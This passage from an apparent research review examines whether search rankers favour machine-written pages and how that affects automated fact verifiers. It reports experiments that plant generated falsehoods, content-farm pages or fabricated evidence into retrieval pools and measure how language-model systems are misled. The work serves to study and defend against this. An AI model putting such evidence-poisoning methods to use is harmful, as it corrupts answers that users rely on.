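| TF-IDF | +0.068 | −0.037 | +0.047 | −0.033 |
| BM25 | +0.087 | −0.002 | +0.120 | +0.040 |
| Query likelihood | +0.099 | −0.021 | +0.191 | +0.088 |
| Divergence from randomness | +0.065 | −0.040 | +0.056 | −0.026 |

With human-written queries, all 32 combinations of method and dataset favoured human-written documents, although one result was not significant. With GPT-4's queries, every combination moved towards machine-written documents, and half favoured each type. The preference disappeared for BM25 on FEVER.

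This matters for verifiers because language models usually write the claims that serve as queries. The results with GPT-4's paraphrases are therefore the better guide, and they suggest that BM25 would be roughly neutral on a collection like FEVER, where tests with human-written claims make it look protective. Claims taken from a chatbot's answer might match machine-written pages even more closely than GPT-4's paraphrases did, especially if the same chatbot wrote the pages, but the experiment did not test this. The results for dense retrievers came from the datasets' original claims, so they don't show whether model-written claims would change those retrievers' preference too.

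Huang and colleagues attribute the result to vocabulary. Language models tend to write "significant" where people write "important", and they use more synonyms. This wider vocabulary gives a document more chances to match some word in the query. But each word occurs less often, which lowers the document's score when the query contains the exact word a human author would have repeated. When the query uses a model's vocabulary, different documents benefit.

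They support this with a derivation for query likelihood, a method that scores a document by how probable its word frequencies make the query. Let P_Q(w) be how often the word w occurs in queries and P_D(w) how often it occurs in a collection of documents. Averaged over all queries and documents,

average score = Σ P_Q(w) × average of log P(w | document) ≤ Σ P_Q(w) log P_D(w)

The right-hand side is highest when documents use words in the same proportions as queries. So a collection whose vocabulary is closer to the queries has a higher upper bound on its average score, regardless of who wrote it.

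The formula's weakness is that it compares upper bounds. The average reaches its upper bound only if every document uses a given word equally often. Huang and colleagues consider the gap small in most cases, but this seems doubtful for words such as "allele", which most documents never use and a few use constantly. Such words often decide a ranking. The average also includes all the documents irrelevant to the query, which never compete for the top places.

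The measurements are more convincing than the derivation. For each of the 16 combinations of dataset and query type, the researchers compared how closely each version of the collection matched the vocabulary of the queries. The difference between versions correlated with ΔMASR at 0.93 to 0.96 for the four methods. Comparing the vocabulary of queries and pages should therefore give a good first estimate of whether a lexical ranker will favor human-written or machine-written text.

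The same study includes a rare test with machine-written text that doesn't paraphrase a human original. Its documents were one human answer and one ChatGPT answer to each question. With the original human questions as queries, all four lexical methods favoured the human answers, with a ΔMASR of +0.15 for BM25. The preference runs in the same direction as in the rewriting experiments, but ChatGPT's answers could also differ from the human ones in length, detail and accuracy, so authorship is only one possible reason for it.

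### Rerankers built on large language models

According to *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), the reranker in large search systems is now often a large language model. Developers either fine-tune the model for ranking or prompt it. A pointwise reranker scores one passage at a time, a pairwise one compares two, and a listwise one orders a whole list. In a verifier, such a model could choose which pages from the search results enter the evidence set.

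The source-bias experiments provide little evidence about these models. MiniLM and monoT5, which favoured the rewrites in the first experiments, are far smaller than these models, and the comparison by Huang and colleagues included no rerankers.

The rival explanations of source bias also differ on which rerankers should show it. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* mentions the idea that neural rankers favour machine-written text because they share an architecture and a style of pretraining with the models that generate it. A reranker built on a large language model has even more in common with those models, so on this view it should be at least as biased as a small one. If the preference comes mainly from relevance labels, a reranker fine-tuned on MS MARCO should have it, but one that only follows a prompt should be less likely to.

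It would be fairly simple to test a pairwise reranker directly by giving it a query with a human-written passage and its machine rewrite, then repeating the comparison with the passages in reverse order, in case the model favours whichever comes first. An unbiased reranker would choose the rewrite about half the time. Testing one model before and after fine-tuning would help separate the two explanations, and using rewrites from several language models would show whether a reranker favours text from its own model family.

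### What an audit of a search engine could establish

VeriScore, SAFE and FACTS & EVIDENCE all depend on Google, which is the hardest ranker to assess. Google does not publish its full ranking method, and a web search engine can use many signals besides the text, such as links from other sites and the age of a page. A slight preference for one style can decide the order of two nearly identical passages in a laboratory test, but on the web these other signals may outweigh it. They could also favour machine-written pages, if the publishers of those pages put more effort into search optimisation. The laboratory figures therefore can't be applied directly to Google's results, even if Google uses some neural rankers with a similar preference.

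An outside auditor could send a set of claims to the engine, collect the top results and estimate how many are machine-written. That would measure how much machine-written text a verifier receives, but not whether the ranking favours it. Suppose 20% of the top results are machine-written. If 10% of the relevant pages in Google's index are machine-written, the ranking favours them, and if 40% are, the ranking pushes them down. The auditor sees only the results and would have to estimate the share among all relevant pages.

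Detection errors add to the uncertainty. If a detector recognises 90% of machine-written pages and wrongly flags 5% of human-written ones, a set of results that is actually 10% machine-written would appear to be 13.5%. Pages that a person drafted and a model polished don't fit neatly into either class. In an AI search tool, a language model also selects which of the retrieved pages to cite, so a surplus of machine-written citations in an audit could come from the search or from that selection.

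To isolate a preference for machine-written text, an auditor would need matched pages. They could, for example, publish human-written articles and machine rewrites of them on comparable new websites, then track which version ranks higher. Even then, the sites might attract different links, or the search engine might treat the two versions as duplicates and show only one. The results would also be weak evidence about established websites, whose reputation may outweigh any effect of wording.

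## How a ranking preference changes the share of machine-written evidence

The argument's third premise is that verifiers search enough machine-written text for a ranker's preference to change the evidence. The size of that change depends on how much machine-written text there is and how strong the preference is.

### Pool share and exposure share

The pool share, p, is the fraction of documents in the collection that are machine-written. The exposure share, e, is the same fraction among the top results, which a verifier uses as evidence. If the ranker has no preference, the two shares are equal on average.

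A simple model describes a preference through odds, the number of machine-written documents for each human-written one. If ranking multiplies the odds by a factor b, then e / (1 − e) = b × p / (1 − p), and so

e = bp / (1 − p + bp)

Suppose a quarter of the pool is machine-written, so the odds of machine-written to human-written text are 1 to 3. With b = 2, the odds in the results are 2 to 3, so the machine-written share, e, is 40%. If b is below 1, the ranking favours human-written text.

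In the paired experiments, where only the wording differs, the five retrievers trained on relevance labels produced an average exposure share of about 55% from a pool share of 50%. This makes b about 0.55 / 0.45, or 1.2. Individual results varied widely. On Climate-FEVER, b was about 1.9 for ANCE and 0.2 for BCE.

The table shows the exposure share for several values of p and b.

| Pool share | b = 0.5 | b = 1.2 | b = 2.1 |
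|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 12% | 19% |
| 24% | 14% | 27% | 40% |
| 33% | 20% | 37% | 51% |
| 50% | 33% | 55% | 68% |

For any b above 1, the largest possible gap between e and p is (√b − 1) / (√b + 1). With b = 1.2, the gap is at most 4.6 percentage points, which is less than half a passage in an evidence set of ten. With b = 2.1, it can reach 18 points.

On the web, b also reflects differences other than wording, such as keywords and links. Even for the same ranker, b varies with how close the competing scores are and how many results the verifier reads.

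### One result or ten

Suppose a claim has five relevant human-written pages, each with a machine-written twin, and a ranker always places the twin directly above its original. A verifier that reads only the top result gets only machine-written evidence. If it reads five results, three are machine-written, and if it reads ten, half are. For this ranker, b is infinite at one result, 1.5 at five and 1 at ten. This is also why Relative Δ shrinks so much between ranks one and five.

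The same limit applies on the open web, where pages don't come in such pairs. If only eight pages address a claim and the verifier reads ten, all eight can enter the evidence set, and a preference among them changes only their order. The preference can change the evidence set most when dozens of pages say much the same thing and compete for ten places. This is more likely for a claim about a common medical treatment than for one about a little-known local politician.

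### How much of the web is machine-written

In the largest recent measurement, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of the web taken between January 2019 and August 2026 by Common Crawl, a public archive. They estimate that about 24% of the pages in the last snapshot contained text written or edited by a language model (95% credible interval 22.9% to 24.4%). The share has risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year in the two years before. Counting edited text suits the question of source bias because the rewrites in the paired experiments were also human text that a model had edited.

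The estimate depends on correcting for the detector's mistakes. In its simplest form, the correction starts from

flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate

The main detector, Open Pangram, caught about 72.5% of fully machine-written English text in benchmarks it hadn't been trained on. It also flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022, when the web contained almost no such text. Given these two rates, the team's estimate that 32.8% of English-only pages are machine-written means that the detector flagged about 27% of them. If it actually catches 90% of the machine-written text on today's web, the true share would be 26%.

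Unlike this formula, the team's statistical model uses different error rates for different kinds of page and adds a second detector, Binoculars, for English text. But on real web pages Binoculars did hardly better than chance, so the result depends mostly on Open Pangram. The narrow interval also depends on the detector's sensitivity on the web staying fairly close to its benchmark value, which nobody can check without a large set of web pages of known authorship. The 17.0% figure for pages with no English is even less reliable, because Open Pangram caught only 36% of the non-English machine-written text in its benchmark, and that text came from 2023 models.

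*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) used the same archive and detector but found a much smaller share, with signs of machine authorship on 10% of 10,000 English-language pages from July 2026. The study did not correct this figure for detector errors, but that explains little of the difference. In the accompanying methodology, Pew Research Center reports that the detector flagged around 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. Using the formula with that false-positive rate and a sensitivity of 72.5%, the corrected share is about 13%, still far below 33%.

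Most of the gap must therefore come from differences in the text each team gave the detector and in how each team set the threshold. Visokay and colleagues extracted the main text of each page and dropped pages where it was shorter than 500 characters. Bestvater and colleagues used Common Crawl's plain-text version of the page, which probably includes menus and other boilerplate that can hide a machine-written passage. They chose their threshold to match the results of a commercial detector, and the two detectors agreed on 96% of the pages compared. For English pages in the summer of 2026, any estimate of the machine-written share from a tenth to a third is defensible.

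Whole websites are easier to classify than single pages, because errors average out. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) scored 15 pages from each site with Binoculars and trained a simple classifier on the spread of the scores. The classifier wrongly labelled 0.12% of human-written sites as mostly machine-written. Of the 117,069 sites sampled from Common Crawl's archives of 2020 to July 2026, 7.3% were mostly machine-written. Among sites whose earliest sampled page dated from the first half of 2026, the share was 20.9%.

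These are lower bounds, since the classifier misses text from the newest models. It recognised nearly all of the test sites that an AI website builder made in 2025, but none of the 67 that the same builder made after an overhaul in September 2026. It also missed every site written by GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5.

Newly published text contains much more machine writing than the web as a whole. Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* estimates that 49.9% of articles from the first quarter of 2026 were mainly machine-written, a share it describes as stable since early 2025. Graphite, an agency that helps companies attract visitors from search engines, averaged the results of three commercial detectors on 55,400 English articles from Common Crawl. Each detector flagged less than 2% of the articles published before ChatGPT. The detectors also missed less than 2% of machine-written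 test articles on average, but those articles came from only three models and had no human editing. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of machine authorship on over a third of the pages dated after ChatGPT's release, but only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date in their code.

A verifier draws on pages that address its claim, and the share of machine-written text among them may be quite different from the web average. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 29.5% of .com pages contain machine-written text, compared with 14.6% of .org pages and about 6% of .edu and .gov pages. The share is 11.6% on the few hundred most central domains, as measured by links from other sites, and 27.5% on the least central ones, which include small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. The pages relevant to a claim about federal tax rules therefore include relatively little machine-written text, at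 least if most are official, while those relevant to a claim about roof repair probably include much more.

### The share in live search results

For a verifier that relies on a commercial search engine, the exposure share matters more than the pool share, and it is easier to measure. Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* covers the first two pages of Google results for 31,493 search phrases in June 2025. The detector classified 14% of the English articles in those results as machine-written. It wrongly flags 4.2% of human-written articles and misses 0.6% of machine-written ones, so the true share was probably nearer 10%.

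Graphite's audit can't determine b, because like any audit of results alone, it didn't measure the pool share among the competing articles. The order of the results is more informative. Only 7% of first-place articles were flagged, half the overall rate. When Graphite randomly picked one machine-written and one human-written article from the results for the same phrase, the human-written one also tended to rank higher. So Google's ranking favoured human-written articles among those that reached the first two pages, though perhaps because of their sites' reputation rather than their wording.

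Bing showed hardly any preference for machine-written sites. In 2025, He and Govindan sent it 10,000 how-to queries and collected the top 20 results for each. Sites that were mostly machine-written had a median rank of 12, against 11 for the others. These machine-written sites made up 13.6% of the sites that could be classified, and at least one appeared in the top ten for 43.8% of the queries. Fewer than a third of the sites had enough suitable pages for the classifier, so the true number of affected queries could be considerably higher.

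AI search tools cite a similar share of machine-written sources. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. A commercial detector classified about 16% of the distinct sources these tools cited as machine-written. Graphite reported a share of 18% for articles cited by ChatGPT and Perplexity in 2025.

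An evidence set of ten web results would thus typically have contained one or two machine-written pages. Under the odds model, source bias could account for only a small part of that share. If wording raised the odds of exposure by a factor of 1.2 and the resulting share was 14%, the share without that effect would be 12%. The preference would then replace about one passage in fifty, or one for every five claims that a verifier checks with ten results each. This shift is small but not negligible for a verifier that checks thousands of claims, since a single page can provide the only support for a false claim.

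### Adding generated pages to search results

In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) raised the share of machine-written pages in the search pool and measured how the results changed. All three work at Naver, which runs a South Korean search engine. They took 1,000 questions with reference answers from MS MARCO and collected ten web pages for each through Google. GPT-5-nano, a small and cheap OpenAI model, then wrote 20 more pages per question. The researchers added one of these to each question's pool in each of 20 rounds, which raised the machine-written share from 0% to 67%.

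In one version of the experiment, the generator imitated a content farm by combining several of the original pages into an article, with instructions to act as a search engine optimisation specialist and include distinctive keywords from the originals. In the other, it wrote a clickbait draft without access to the originals, then replaced names and numbers with plausible but wrong ones. Two rankers, BM25 and GPT-5-nano itself, chose the top ten pages from each pool. The table gives the exposure share and the value of b it implies.

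| Ranker | Pool share | Optimised pages, e | b | Falsified pages, e | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 33% | 42.9% | 1.5 | 14.0% | 0.3 |
| BM25 | 50% | 68.1% | 2.1 | 24.3% | 0.3 |
| BM25 | 67% | 81.0% | 2.1 | 19.0% | 0.1 |
| GPT-5-nano | 33% | 45.1% | 1.6 | 0.02% | under 0.001 |
| GPT-5-nano | 50% | 76.0% | 3.2 | 0.01% | under 0.001 |
| GPT-5-nano | 67% | 80.0% | 2.0 | 0.09% | under 0.001 |

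Both rankers strongly favoured the optimised pages. When half of the pool was generated, BM25 gave those pages 68.1% of the places, so b was 0.681 / 0.319, or about 2.1. The values of b were lower at a pool share of 33% partly because the pool had only five generated pages, which could fill at most half of the top ten. On average, more than four of the five got in.

With BM25, b was the same at 50% and 67%, as the odds model assumes, but with GPT-5-nano it dropped from 3.2 to 2.0. By the last round, the language-model ranker exposed slightly less generated content than BM25, although Yu and colleagues write that it consistently exposed more.

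GPT-5-nano, which wrote the answers, raised the share of generated pages further through its choice of citations. With BM25 and an equal pool, generated pages made up 68% of the pages it received and 77% of those it cited, which multiplied the odds by another 1.6. GPT-5-nano had also written the generated pages, so it may have favoured its own style, but they may also have been easier to cite because they gathered the relevant facts in one place.

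The accuracy of the answers hardly changed despite this turnover in the evidence, staying between 67.7% and 69.5% with BM25 and between 68.4% and 70.9% with the language-model ranker. With 1,000 questions, each figure has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so these differences could be due to chance.

### Why the optimised pages did well

GPT-5-mini, a larger model, compared every page with the reference answer and judged 66.8% of the optimised pages correct, against 51.7% of the originals. By this measure, replacing originals with generated pages improved the evidence, which makes the stable accuracy less surprising.

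That doesn't make machine-written pages more reliable in general. Each optimised page drew on several originals, which gave it several chances to include the right answer. If two originals were each correct 51.7% of the time, independently, at least one would be correct 77% of the time. Pages about the same question tend to contain the same mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller, but it could still easily explain the difference. The reference answers also date from 2016, so a page with more recent information may have been counted as wrong.

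The experiment shows that generated pages can take over a set of search results, but it doesn't establish source bias as the cause. The generator was told to include keywords that help a page rank, and there were no human-written pages produced under the same instructions for comparison. BM25's results suggest that the keywords had an effect. In paired tests with human-written queries, BM25 favoured human-written text or was roughly neutral, yet here it more than doubled the odds of generated pages. The language-model ranker had a higher b of 3.2 when the pool contained equal numbers of human-written and generated pages, which may reflect an added preference for machine-written style, but its advantage over BM25 disappeared when generated pages made up 67% of the pool.

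The pools were also small. The ranker had to fill ten places from only 10 to 30 pages, all on the topic of the question, while a search engine chooses among far more candidates. Some of the original pages were probably machine-written too, given the share that Graphite found in Google's results, which would put the true pool share in the first round above zero. The experiment didn't include dense retrievers, the subject of most research on source bias.

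### Falsified pages

The falsified pages did much worse, making up between 14% and 24% of BM25's top ten, always well below their share of the pool. Their share of the top ten fell from 24.3% to 19.0% when their number in the pool doubled from ten to twenty. This can happen because BM25's scores depend on word rarity and average page length, which change as pages are added to the collection. If every page had kept its score, adding generated pages could not have reduced their number in the top ten.

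The language-model ranker excluded almost all the falsified pages. Even in the last round, they took only nine of the 10,000 places across all questions. Yu and colleagues treat this as resilience to adversarial content, but the ranker can't have been sorting pages by correctness alone. The judge rated 38.4% of the falsified pages as correct and nearly half of the originals as incorrect. In a pool with twenty falsified pages and ten originals, that makes roughly eight correct falsified pages and five correct originals, so a ranker that put correct pages first would have let in several falsified ones.

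The ranker must have distinguished these pages by something else, perhaps their clickbait style or lack of detail. The optimised pages differed from them in source material and keywords as well as accuracy, so the comparison doesn't show how the ranker would treat a well-researched, optimised page with one wrong fact. Such a page is more worrying for fact verification because it could rank highly despite its error.

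At most 0.5% of the answering model's citations were to falsified pages. With BM25, accuracy still fell from 68.2% to 65.6% over the 20 rounds. The decline is about the size of the margin of error, and it could have occurred because falsified pages displaced good ones.

### When results shape the next pool

So far, this section has treated the pool share as fixed. A feedback loop arises if search results also influence what people publish next, for example because writers and content farms base new pages on whatever ranks highly. Yu and colleagues cite *Spiral of Silence* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024), a case study on question answering, as earlier work on such loops. Yu and colleagues' own experiment has no loop, because the optimised pages drew only on the originals and the researchers set the pool share themselves.

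In the odds model, the outcome of a loop depends strongly on the assumptions. In an extreme version, each round replaces the whole pool with pages in the same proportions as the previous results, which multiplies the odds by b. Machine-written text that starts at 24% of the pool then becomes the majority after seven rounds if b is 1.2, and after two if b is 2.1. If each round replaces only a tenth of the pool, machine-written text takes about sixty rounds to become the majority when b is 1.2. If b is below 1, its share shrinks.

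The evidence from live search doesn't clearly show that b is above 1, and commercial incentives may even work against a loop. Graphite suggests that the machine-written share of new articles levelled off near 50% because publishers found that such articles rank poorly. This explanation is a guess by a company with an interest in the subject. But across the web as a whole, Visokay and colleagues found the machine-written share rising faster than before, mostly on sites with few links.

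Training could also create a feedback loop, since retrievers trained on machine-written passages came to favour such passages more. If developers keep training on web text as more of it becomes machine-written, b could rise along with p, and estimates of the exposure share based on past measurements of both would be too low.

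## How machine-written evidence leads to false support

A set of ten web results typically contains one or two machine-written pages. These pages make false support more common if they repeat the error being checked more often than the pages they displace, and if the verifier accepts what they state as support for the claim.

### Why source bias does not by itself favour errors

Source-bias experiments compare passages with machine rewrites that keep their meaning. A faithful rewrite is as accurate as its original, so even a ranker that always put the rewrite first would leave the share of errors in the evidence about the same. In their study of lexical search, Huang and colleagues suggested that retrieval can magnify errors in machine-written text and gave source bias as an example, but they didn't measure this. The preference can add errors only if machine-written pages contain more of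 them, or contain errors more like those in the claim.

A ranker could still limit the harm if it put true passages above false ones. Wu, Zeng and Ding (2025), in *Fact or Facsimile?*, tested 12 retrievers and rerankers on text openings with four possible continuations each, one true and three with a small error. In one item, the true continuation mentions a "Telegraph Bill" and a false one mentions a "Wireless Bill". The retrievers typically gave the true continuation the highest score in 25% to 35% of items, where random choice would give 25%. The underlying language models gave the true continuation the lowest perplexity in 60% to 70% of items.

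The test is hard because the continuations differ by only a word or two, and retrieval training doesn't teach models to notice such differences. Searching for evidence can be just as hard. A page that names the right award for Eric Hacker may differ by one word from a page that names the wrong one, and a query containing the false claim matches the wrong page better.

*LLM-Generated Fake News Induces Truth Decay in News Ecosystem* (Hu, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) tested how rankers order true and false text after a language model has rewritten both. The experiment used two neural news recommenders, which rank articles by how well they suit a reader's history. Half of the candidate articles were real celebrity news and half were fake. When all the candidates were human-written, real news filled 56% to 57% of the top five places. When the researchers added a machine paraphrase of every candidate,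 that share fell to between 52% and 54%.

Real news lost part of its ranking lead over fake news even when both were paraphrased in the same way. Fake news caught up only when Llama 3.1 had rewritten the fake articles to be "more convincing" while the real ones were simply paraphrased, so that comparison was uneven. Hu and colleagues point to perplexity as the explanation, because real news had the lower perplexity among human-written articles, but fake news did among machine-written ones. If they are right, a preference for predictable wording could favour true articles in one collection and false ones in another. The recommenders selected the false articles themselves, but the experiment stopped at ranking and did not involve checking any claims.

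### Three ways for errors to enter

A model can introduce an error even when the prompt doesn't ask for anything false. For example, in *On the Risk of Misinformation Pollution with Large Language Models*, Pan, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 for a background document on the minimum effectiveness that Anthony Fauci, in June 2020, hoped a COVID-19 vaccine would have. The model wrote that he would be satisfied with 50%, but the accepted answer was 70% to 75%.

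Human authors make mistakes too, so errors in machine-written pages support the argument only if they are more common than errors in human-written pages. They may not be, since the optimised pages in Yu and colleagues' experiment agreed with the reference answers more often than the human pages they drew on.

**Shared errors.** Verifiers often check claims written by a language model, whose errors are not a random sample of all possible errors. The risk of false support depends on how often pages repeat the model's particular mistake. Suppose that 10% of human-written pages are wrong on some point, split evenly among ten different errors, so that 1% repeat the claim's error. If only 5% of machine-written pages are wrong but four in five of those make the same mistake as the claim, 4% repeat it. The machine-written pages would be half as likely to be wrong overall but four times as likely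 to support this false claim.

Different models invent some of the same things. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) examined code in the programming language Rust that refers to things that don't exist. Of the invented modules (units of code that a program can import), 55% appeared in the output of more than one model, compared with 25% for other kinds of invention. A chatbot's false claim about such a module could therefore find support in a tutorial written by a different model, even if neither model copied the other.

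Multiple-choice tests show the same tendency. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree more in their errors. In *Shared Imagination* (2024), 13 models answered questions that they or other models had made up about imaginary things. They chose the "correct" answer 54% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

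These tests overstate how much models' errors would overlap in free text, because a multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers. With three wrong options, two models that erred at random would agree a third of the time. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested four models on 46 difficult science questions. All four got six of them wrong, but for at least one pair of models, the agreement on wrong answers could have been due to chance. The Rust figures are closer to what a verifier would find on the web, though code is a special case.

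**Lost independence.** Several pages can also repeat an error because they restate the same source. For each question, Yu and colleagues generated 20 optimised articles by recombining ten originals. If each article had drawn on three originals, a mistake in one original could have reached about six of the 20 articles. Ten search results could then look like independent sources but rest on only two or three. People also copy from one another, as when newspapers reprint an agency report, but a language model can quickly produce many versions in different words, which are harder to recognise as copies.

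Mistakes a model adds when generating text change how often a page is wrong. Shared errors and lost independence also affect whether pages are wrong at the same time. A simple calculation shows how much that can matter.

### An illustrative example

The numbers in this example are invented, except for two of the exposure shares. A verifier reads five passages and marks a false claim as supported if at least three repeat it. A machine-written passage repeats the claim with probability 0.2 and a human-written one with probability 0.1.

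If machine-written text has an exposure share e and all errors are independent, any one passage repeats the claim with probability

q = 0.2e + 0.1(1 − e)

and the probability that at least three of the five do so is

false support = 10q³(1 − q)² + 5q⁴(1 − q) + q⁵

At an exposure share of 50%, q is 0.15 and the three terms are 0.0244, 0.0022 and 0.0001, which add up to 2.7%. At 68%, q is 0.168 and the total is 3.6%.

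Now suppose that the machine-written passages all err together. With probability 0.2 every one of them repeats the claim, and otherwise none does. Leaving out human errors, false support then requires that the machine-written passages share the error and that at least three of the five passages are machine-written:

false support = 0.2 × [10e³(1 − e)² + 5e⁴(1 − e) + e⁵]

At 50%, the bracketed term is 0.5 and the result is 10%. At 68%, the bracketed term is 0.81 and the result is 16%. Including human errors would raise the results to 12% and 17%.

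| Exposure share | Independent errors | Machine-written passages err together |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.7% | 10.0% |
| 55% | 2.9% | 11.9% |
| 68% | 3.6% | 16.2% |

A machine-written passage is wrong equally often in both columns. At an exposure share of 50%, making the errors coincide nearly quadruples false support. Raising the share to 68% increases false support by a third if errors are independent and by about 60% if they coincide. In this example, the correlation between errors matters more than the ranker's preference. The 68% is also a high estimate of that preference, since it comes from pages optimised for search. Raising the share from 50% to 55%, the figure from the paired experiments, increases false support by only 0.3 percentage points if errors are independent and 1.9 if they coincide.

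The example also shows that the fourth premise is stronger than it needs to be, because a preference for machine-written text can do harm even when that text is no less accurate, if its errors coincide. Suppose machine-written passages repeat the claim with probability 0.1, just like human-written ones. If errors are independent, false support stays at 0.9% whatever the exposure share. If the machine-written passages err together, false support rises from 5% to 8% as their share goes from 50% to 68%.

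These results depend on the majority rule. Some verifiers instead accept a claim if one page supports it and none contradicts it. If the pages that don't repeat the error also don't mention the point, one mistaken page is enough for false support, and at least one mistake is more likely when errors are independent. With the original probabilities and an exposure share of 50%, the rate of false support would be 56% with independent errors and 38% if the machine-written passages erred together. Correlated errors increase false support when the evidence includes pages that would otherwise outvote or contradict a single mistake.

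Shared errors can weaken a majority vote among language models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. If 15 models erred independently and each was right only 70% of the time, the majority would be right about 95% of the time.

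### Planted documents in question answering

The argument's fifth premise concerns whether a system accepts false evidence, and most experiments on it first add generated falsehoods to the evidence. In the early study by Pan and colleagues, the system answered questions instead of checking claims. The team added one generated document per question to a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages or 3.3 million news passages, then had GPT-3.5 answer from the top ten passages found by the dense retriever DPR. The table shows, in percent, how often a generated passage reached the top ten and how often the answer exactly matched an accepted one.

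| Generated document | Wikipedia, in top ten | Wikipedia, correct | COVID-19 news, in top ten | COVID-19 news, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 37.1 | – | 20.5 |
| Background document, no false answer supplied | 63.1 | 35.1 | 25.5 | 16.8 |
| New document supporting a false answer | 49.7 | 30.1 | 18.6 | 13.8 |
| Human passage edited to give the false answer | 67.1 | 27.3 | 40.4 | 15.4 |
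| False answer restated in ten ways | 48.9 | 23.7 | 54.7 | 9.3 |

The background documents show the effect of ordinary mistakes, since they were GPT-3.5's attempts at correct answers. These mistakes did little damage on Wikipedia questions and more on news questions, where GPT-3.5 had less knowledge and good evidence was scarcer in the collection.

Restating the false answer reduced accuracy the most. On Wikipedia questions, the restatements reached the top ten about as often as the new documents but lowered accuracy by almost twice as much (13.5 points against 7.1). This fits the idea that repetition makes a model more likely to accept an error, even when every repetition has the same origin. However, the restatements also filled nearly twice as many passages in the collection and answered the question more directly, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of repetition. BM25 retrieved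 the restatements for 97% of the Wikipedia questions, and GPT-3.5's accuracy with BM25 fell from 28.2% to 3.5%.

The ranker picked these falsehoods out of millions of passages, but the researchers had written them for the exact test questions and had no human-written documents with the same false answers for comparison. The edited human passages kept most of their original wording and still reached DPR's top ten more often than either kind of newly written document. This suggests that the high rankings came mainly from fit to the question, and that source bias may have contributed little. The scores count only lost correct answers, so they don't measure how often GPT-3.5 adopted the planted answer.

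### Polluted evidence in image checking

*Mitigating GenAI-powered Evidence Pollution for Out-of-Context Misinformation Detection* (Yan, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested systems that do return a true-or-false verdict. These detectors use texts and images from a web search to decide whether a news photograph belongs with its caption. For each photograph and caption, GPT-4 wrote short texts about the caption's main subject, or texts that supported or refuted the caption, and an image generator produced variants of the photograph. Some texts contained invented details, such as the statement that the youth channel BBC Three focused mainly on political debates.

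The researchers mixed this material directly into the search results, so no search engine selected it. They justify this by citing the news-recommendation study, in which generated articles filled more than half of the top five places. But that study tested a recommender, not a search engine, and half of its candidate articles were generated, so we can't infer from it how often such material would appear in real search results.

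The accuracy of all four detectors fell by at least nine percentage points. A fall in accuracy can mean either that the detector accepts more false claims or that it rejects more true ones, and only the first is false support. The published figures make it possible to separate the two. With the F1 score for false claims, the share of all test claims that a detector correctly rejects is

correctly rejected = F1 × (1 − accuracy) / [2 × (1 − F1)]

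The test has a fixed number of false claims, so any drop in this share comes from false claims that the detector now accepts. The table gives accuracy (in percent) before and after the addition, and the resulting change in false support (in percentage points of all claims). NewsCLIPpings is a synthetic test set and VERITE comes from fact-checking sites.

| Detector | NewsCLIPpings, accuracy | Change in false support | VERITE, accuracy | Change in false support |
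|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCN | 84.3 → 71.8 | +16 | 67.3 → 55.9 | +18 |
| RED-DOT | 85.0 → 73.8 | −3 | 64.3 → 48.8 | +10 |
| SNIFFER | 88.9 → 76.4 | +8 | 73.7 → 59.4 | +9 |
| GPT-4o | 87.3 → 77.7 | +1 | 77.5 → 64.3 | −1 |

CCN lost accuracy entirely through false support. GPT-4o, the only general-purpose language model among the four, lost almost as much accuracy as CCN on NewsCLIPpings and more on VERITE, but nearly all of its new errors were true claims that it now rejected, probably partly because some of the generated texts argued against the captions. Polluted evidence can therefore make all the verifiers less accurate without pushing all of them towards false support.

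The results also transfer poorly to text claims. Each false item in NewsCLIPpings pairs a photograph of one event with the caption of another, so the caption itself may well be true. In one item, the photograph shows the tennis player Tim Henman, but the caption is about the politician Nick Clegg in Oldham. When given generated texts about Clegg's campaign there, SNIFFER accepted the pair. Its output still identified the man as Henman and noted that he didn't match the caption, but the other evidence outweighed that mismatch in the verdict.

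Yan and colleagues also had twenty participants judge ten false items before and after reading the polluted evidence, and 41.84% of the initially correct verdicts were wrong afterwards. The participants recognised only 29.83% of the generated texts as machine-written. No comparison group read human-written evidence for the same items, so the test shows that supporting evidence can mislead people but not that machine writing made it more persuasive. With ten items, a few unusually convincing ones could also account for much of the effect.

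### Tests on text claims

Du, Bosselut and Manning inserted generated falsehoods into a fact checker's evidence base in 2022, before ChatGPT, as Yan and colleagues recount. *The Facade of Truth* (2026) shows that newer models remain vulnerable to false evidence. Without fabricated evidence, GPT-5 recognised 96.0% of the false claims in one test as misinformation. A baseline method of fabricating evidence lowered this only to 94.0%, but two rounds of the researchers' own strategy lowered it to 58.8%. Three other models fell to between 52% and 59%.

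This result is the clearest support for the fifth premise, because the failures are cases of false support. It also shows that the effect depends heavily on the quality of the fabrication. Web pages with ordinary errors have not been repeatedly revised to be convincing, so their effect may be closer to the baseline's two percentage points. The experimenters supplied all of the evidence, so no ranker affected the result.

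*ReliableRAG* (2026) plants three generated documents per question, all supporting the same wrong answer, while the standard systems in its comparison read the top five passages. If the retriever picks all three, they form a majority, as in the illustrative example. The planted documents are deliberately not independent, so the results describe the effect of coordinated falsehoods. A single mistaken page could have much less effect.

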